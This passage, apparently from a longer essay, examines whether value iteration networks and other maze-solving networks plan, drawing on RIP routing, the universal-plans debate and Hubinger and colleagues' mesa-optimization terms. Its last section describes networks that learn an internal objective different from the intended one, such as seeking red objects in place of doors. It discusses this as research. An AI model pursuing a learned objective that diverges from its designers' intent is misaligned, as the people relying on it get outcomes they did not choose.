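Suppose the cells of the ring are routers, and router 3 has to send a message to router 0. Router 2 reports a distance of 2, and router 4 reports a distance of 4. Router 3 adds 1 to each, records the smaller total, 3, and forwards the message to router 2. If router 1 fails, the reported distances eventually change, and router 3 forwards messages to router 4 instead.

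The connection with value iteration is historical as well as formal. The RFC Editor's *Routing Information Protocol*, an early specification of RIP, traces the method to Bellman's equation and dynamic programming. According to *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998), computer networks have used the algorithm since the early days of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

The case against planning then goes as follows:

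1. Routers that use RIP run essentially the same update as value iteration in a maze.
2. People don't usually say that these routers plan.
3. Two systems that run the same update should get the same description.
4. So value iteration in a maze isn't planning either. It is a fixed routing procedure.

Two further observations support the conclusion. The algorithm applies the same update in every maze and for every goal position. It also never builds a whole route, judges it and rejects it. Each cell holds only a number, computed from its neighbours' numbers.

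One reply is that a maze solver receives the whole map, whereas no RIP router has a map of the network. Under Sutton and Barto's definition, that difference would matter. But a single cell in a VIN is in much the same position as a router, since each update gives it only its neighbours' values. If the VIN as a whole has a model, spread over its cells, then the computer network as a whole has one too, spread over its links. The comparison seems fair if it compares whole systems.

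The argument from common usage is weaker. Bellman's routing paper was about finding the quickest way between cities by road, and choosing a road route in advance is an ordinary example of planning. If the same update should always get the same description, one could equally argue that routers plan, because a program that uses the update to plan a car journey is planning. The choice of word seems to depend on the field. Network engineers call the calculation routing, and reinforcement learning researchers call it planning.

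The fixed rule doesn't settle whether these networks plan, either. A\*, a standard search algorithm, keeps a list of partly explored routes and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. It follows the same instructions for every map, yet few people would deny that it plans. Any program is a fixed rule at some level. Lee and colleagues still called their network a path planner after removing the VIN's maximum operation.

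The fact that the goal is an input also doesn't count against value iteration. Every general planner takes its goal as an input, because a planner with one goal built in would be useless for any other.

The remaining objection is that value iteration never forms and rejects a candidate route. The k-step identity shows that it does reject routes, in groups, every time a maximum discards the smaller of two numbers. Unlike A\*, it has no partial routes that one could print out, so the objection succeeds only if planning requires each candidate to be stored separately in memory. That is a possible definition, but it makes planning depend on how a program stores its alternatives rather than on whether it compares them.

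So value iteration is both planning and fixed routing. The routing view is right that this planning is very limited, because the procedure can solve only one kind of problem and the model and the goal have to come from somewhere else.

### Universal plans

Another doubt about a trained network is that all the planning may have happened during training, and the network now only looks up the results. AI researchers had a similar dispute about robots in the late 1980s.

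Classical planners took a starting state and a goal and produced a list of actions, which could easily fail if anything unexpected happened. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed specifying only the goal and working out in advance how to react in every anticipated situation. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them over. With a *universal plan*, the robot could carry on from wherever the blocks ended up.

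Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied in 1989 that such plans would be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. "Stop and think" is not such an action. If a robot has $n$ sensors that each read 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ possible situations. With $a$ actions that can each be on or off, the number of universal plans is

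$$(2^a)^{2^n}.$$

A circuit with $g$ logic gates can be wired in at most

$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

ways, since there are 16 types of two-input gate and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. Small circuits are therefore far too few to cover all the universal plans, and a typical plan needs a number of gates on the order of $2^n$. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must look, then think, and only then leap.

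The walls of an 8 × 8 map alone amount to 64 such sensors, which gives about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ situations. The VIN for maps of that size has only a few thousand weights yet succeeds on nearly all new maps, so it clearly isn't looking up a separate stored answer for each situation.

However, that doesn't prove the network plans. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit.

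Chapman's example was Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. It finds the bottom block of the stack, looks for another block with the same label, clears away anything on top of it, puts that block in place and moves up to the next. With 45 blocks there are about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its central part is a circuit of 152 gates, connected to a visual system that can move a few markers around the scene. It has no model of the world and never looks ahead. A small program can handle an enormous number of new situations without planning, so a maze solver's success on new mazes can't show that it plans.

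In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) later proved that universal plans for planning problems in general can't be both small and fast unless the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of levels of difficult problem classes, collapses. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't. But small, fast universal plans exist wherever an algorithm can find shortest plans quickly. Such a universal plan runs the algorithm, outputs only the first action of the plan it finds, and runs it again after the agent has moved.

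Breadth-first search finds shortest paths quickly in any maze, so this construction works for mazes. The resulting program is a planner, and by Ginsberg's definition it is also a universal plan. No one could decide which of the two to call it from its inputs and outputs alone.

An agent that replans after each step may never reach the goal unless every plan is a shortest route. On the open ring, a planner could choose the five-move route from cell 3, which starts with a step to cell 4, and then the four-move route from cell 4, which goes back through cell 3. Both routes lead to the goal, but an agent following these plans would move back and forth between the two cells forever. Value iteration avoids this because each move it produces brings the agent closer to the goal.

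Mazes are therefore a poor place to look for a sharp line between planning and reacting. Sokoban is better because, as Taufeeque and colleagues note, it is PSPACE-complete. No fast general method is known or expected for such problems, so a network has more to gain from extra computation on a hard level. Ginsberg himself had suggested a similar test, proposing that cognitive behaviour might be distinguished by the ability to do better with more mental effort. Value iteration has this ability only until its values settle, after which further sweeps are useless.

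The remaining dispute is about timing. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans as stored reactions, which take up space but save time when the robot has to act. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg accepted a distinction between plans that specify a reaction for every situation and plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. For a maze network, this suggests asking when the computation happens and whether a new map triggers it.

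In a VIN, the finished value map is a universal plan in Schoppers's sense, since it covers every cell and doesn't depend on the start. But the network computes that map only after it receives the maze, with weights already fixed by training, so the thinking that Ginsberg wanted takes place after the maze is seen and before the agent moves.

Placing a wall at cell 1 of the ring shows the difference. An agent that keeps the old value map still moves from the start to cell 2 and gets stuck, while one that reruns the sweeps moves to cell 4 instead. The first agent relies on stored results and the second plans again, although both may contain the same network.

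A VIN with ten iterations is a fixed circuit from maps to moves, but it still computes the intermediate values each time, so unrolling the sweeps into a chain of layers doesn't turn them into a lookup table. Ginsberg conceded that a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates. He thought such a computer could still succeed because the world has regularities to exploit, and Chapman used the same reason to defend systems that don't plan.

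### Four methods under the definitions

The table applies the definitions to the Bellman maximum, the sum over walks in CRAM+z, dead-end filling, and the path marking that transformers do in trees.

| Method | Takes a model and produces a policy | Searches for a high score on an explicit objective | Behaves like a planner on new problems | New map triggers the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman maximum | Yes | Yes, if merged routes count | Yes | Yes |
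| Sum over walks | Yes | Only when choosing among neighbours | Yes | Yes |
| Dead-end filling | Yes, without loops | No | Yes, without loops | Yes |
| Path marking | Yes, in trees | No | Mostly, in trees | Yes |

Only the search definition clearly separates the methods. The timing test rules out stored answers, but all four methods pass it. Many shortcuts would also pass, such as checking which neighbouring cells are open and moving to the one nearest the goal.

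The sum over walks is the least obvious case. It discards no walks, so its numbers describe how a random walker would fare, and the agent uses them only to choose among its neighbours. Sutton and Barto describe similar methods called *rollout algorithms*, which estimate how well a simple policy would do after each possible move, usually by simulation, and choose the move with the best estimate. They count these algorithms as planning, even though the purpose is to improve on the simple policy, not to find the best one. The sum over walks fits this description well, since it guarantees a route to the goal but not a shortest one.

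Most of the computation in CRAM+z's hidden layer is evaluation rather than search, by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But the faster the signal fades, the closer its ranking of cells gets to the ranking a true maximum would give, and there is no natural point at which search begins.

In a maze without loops, dead-end filling literally meets Sutton and Barto's definition of planning, because it takes a map and leaves the agent with a path to follow. But they also say that the planning methods they discuss, which search through states, all compute values as a step toward a policy. Dead-end filling computes no values, and it would close the same cells regardless of the length of the remaining path or any penalties along it.

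Path marking involves even less comparison. In the 15-node tree, the transformer finds one of the eight routes down from the root by climbing from the goal, without evaluating the other seven. Its behaviour looks like that of a planner that picked the right route out of eight. Its fixed number of layers also limits how much extra computing time it could use, unless it writes out more of the path.

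The search definition is more useful here than the others because it yields predictions. A method that compares routes by a score should change its choice when the scores change, for example when crossing one corridor carries a penalty or a second goal offers a larger reward. Dead-end filling and path marking don't use a score. This difference may matter whether or not we call any of these methods "planning".

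Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Value iteration illustrates the uncertainty, because its objective is about as explicit as an objective can be, but whether it searches depends on whether merged routes count as searched.

### Where the goal resides

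The routing view treats the goal as one more input, like the address on a message. This is accurate for He and Wu's planner, which activates whichever cell it is given as the goal, and for RIP, where the destinations are also given. A VIN's input includes a goal image, but value spreads from wherever the reward map is high, and a trained function produces that map.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things would earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go for either.

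Suppose a VIN has learned this task from coloured pictures and now receives the open ring, with a blue door at cell 0 and a red object at cell 5. If its reward function responds to doors, value spreads from cell 0 and the agent moves from the start to cell 2. If it responds to red, value spreads from cell 5 and the agent moves to cell 4. Networks with these two reward functions can have the same kernels, maximum and number of sweeps, because their goals differ only in the reward function's weights.

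The picture does not identify the goal cell for either network, so each had to learn what counts as a goal. The description "a fixed routine that takes the goal as input" therefore fits each network's sweeps, but not the network as a whole.

Tamar and colleagues designed the VIN with this freedom in mind. They assume only that solving some decision problem would help with the real task, and they leave training to find that problem's rewards. In their grid-world experiments, training by imitation rewarded the network for matching a planner's moves rather than for reaching a goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the *base objective* used in training was to copy those moves. The *mesa-objective* that the trained network uses is to collect as much of its internal reward as possible.

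A VIN's objective can differ from the intended one without any confusion about doors. If its wall penalties are too small to make long detours worthwhile, its objective is slightly different from "reach the goal by a legal route" and closer to "reach the goal with the lowest total penalty, including penalties for walls". When such a VIN sends its agent into a wall on a large map, it is planning competently for its own objective.

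It is difficult to infer an agent's aim from a reward map because quite different reward maps can fit the same behaviour. For example, penalties of 1 and 10 produce identical routes on any layout without long detours. A reward map is also better evidence about what a VIN's sweeps maximise than about the agent's moves, because the final layer comes between the sweeps and the moves.

Other networks divide the goal differently between input and weights. In CRAM+z, the designers fixed the signal to always start at the goal cell. Mini and colleagues' cheese-seeking agent is drawn partly to the cheese in the picture and partly to the top-right corner. The pull towards the corner must come from the weights, because it persists when the maze has no cheese and nothing in the picture marks that corner as a goal.
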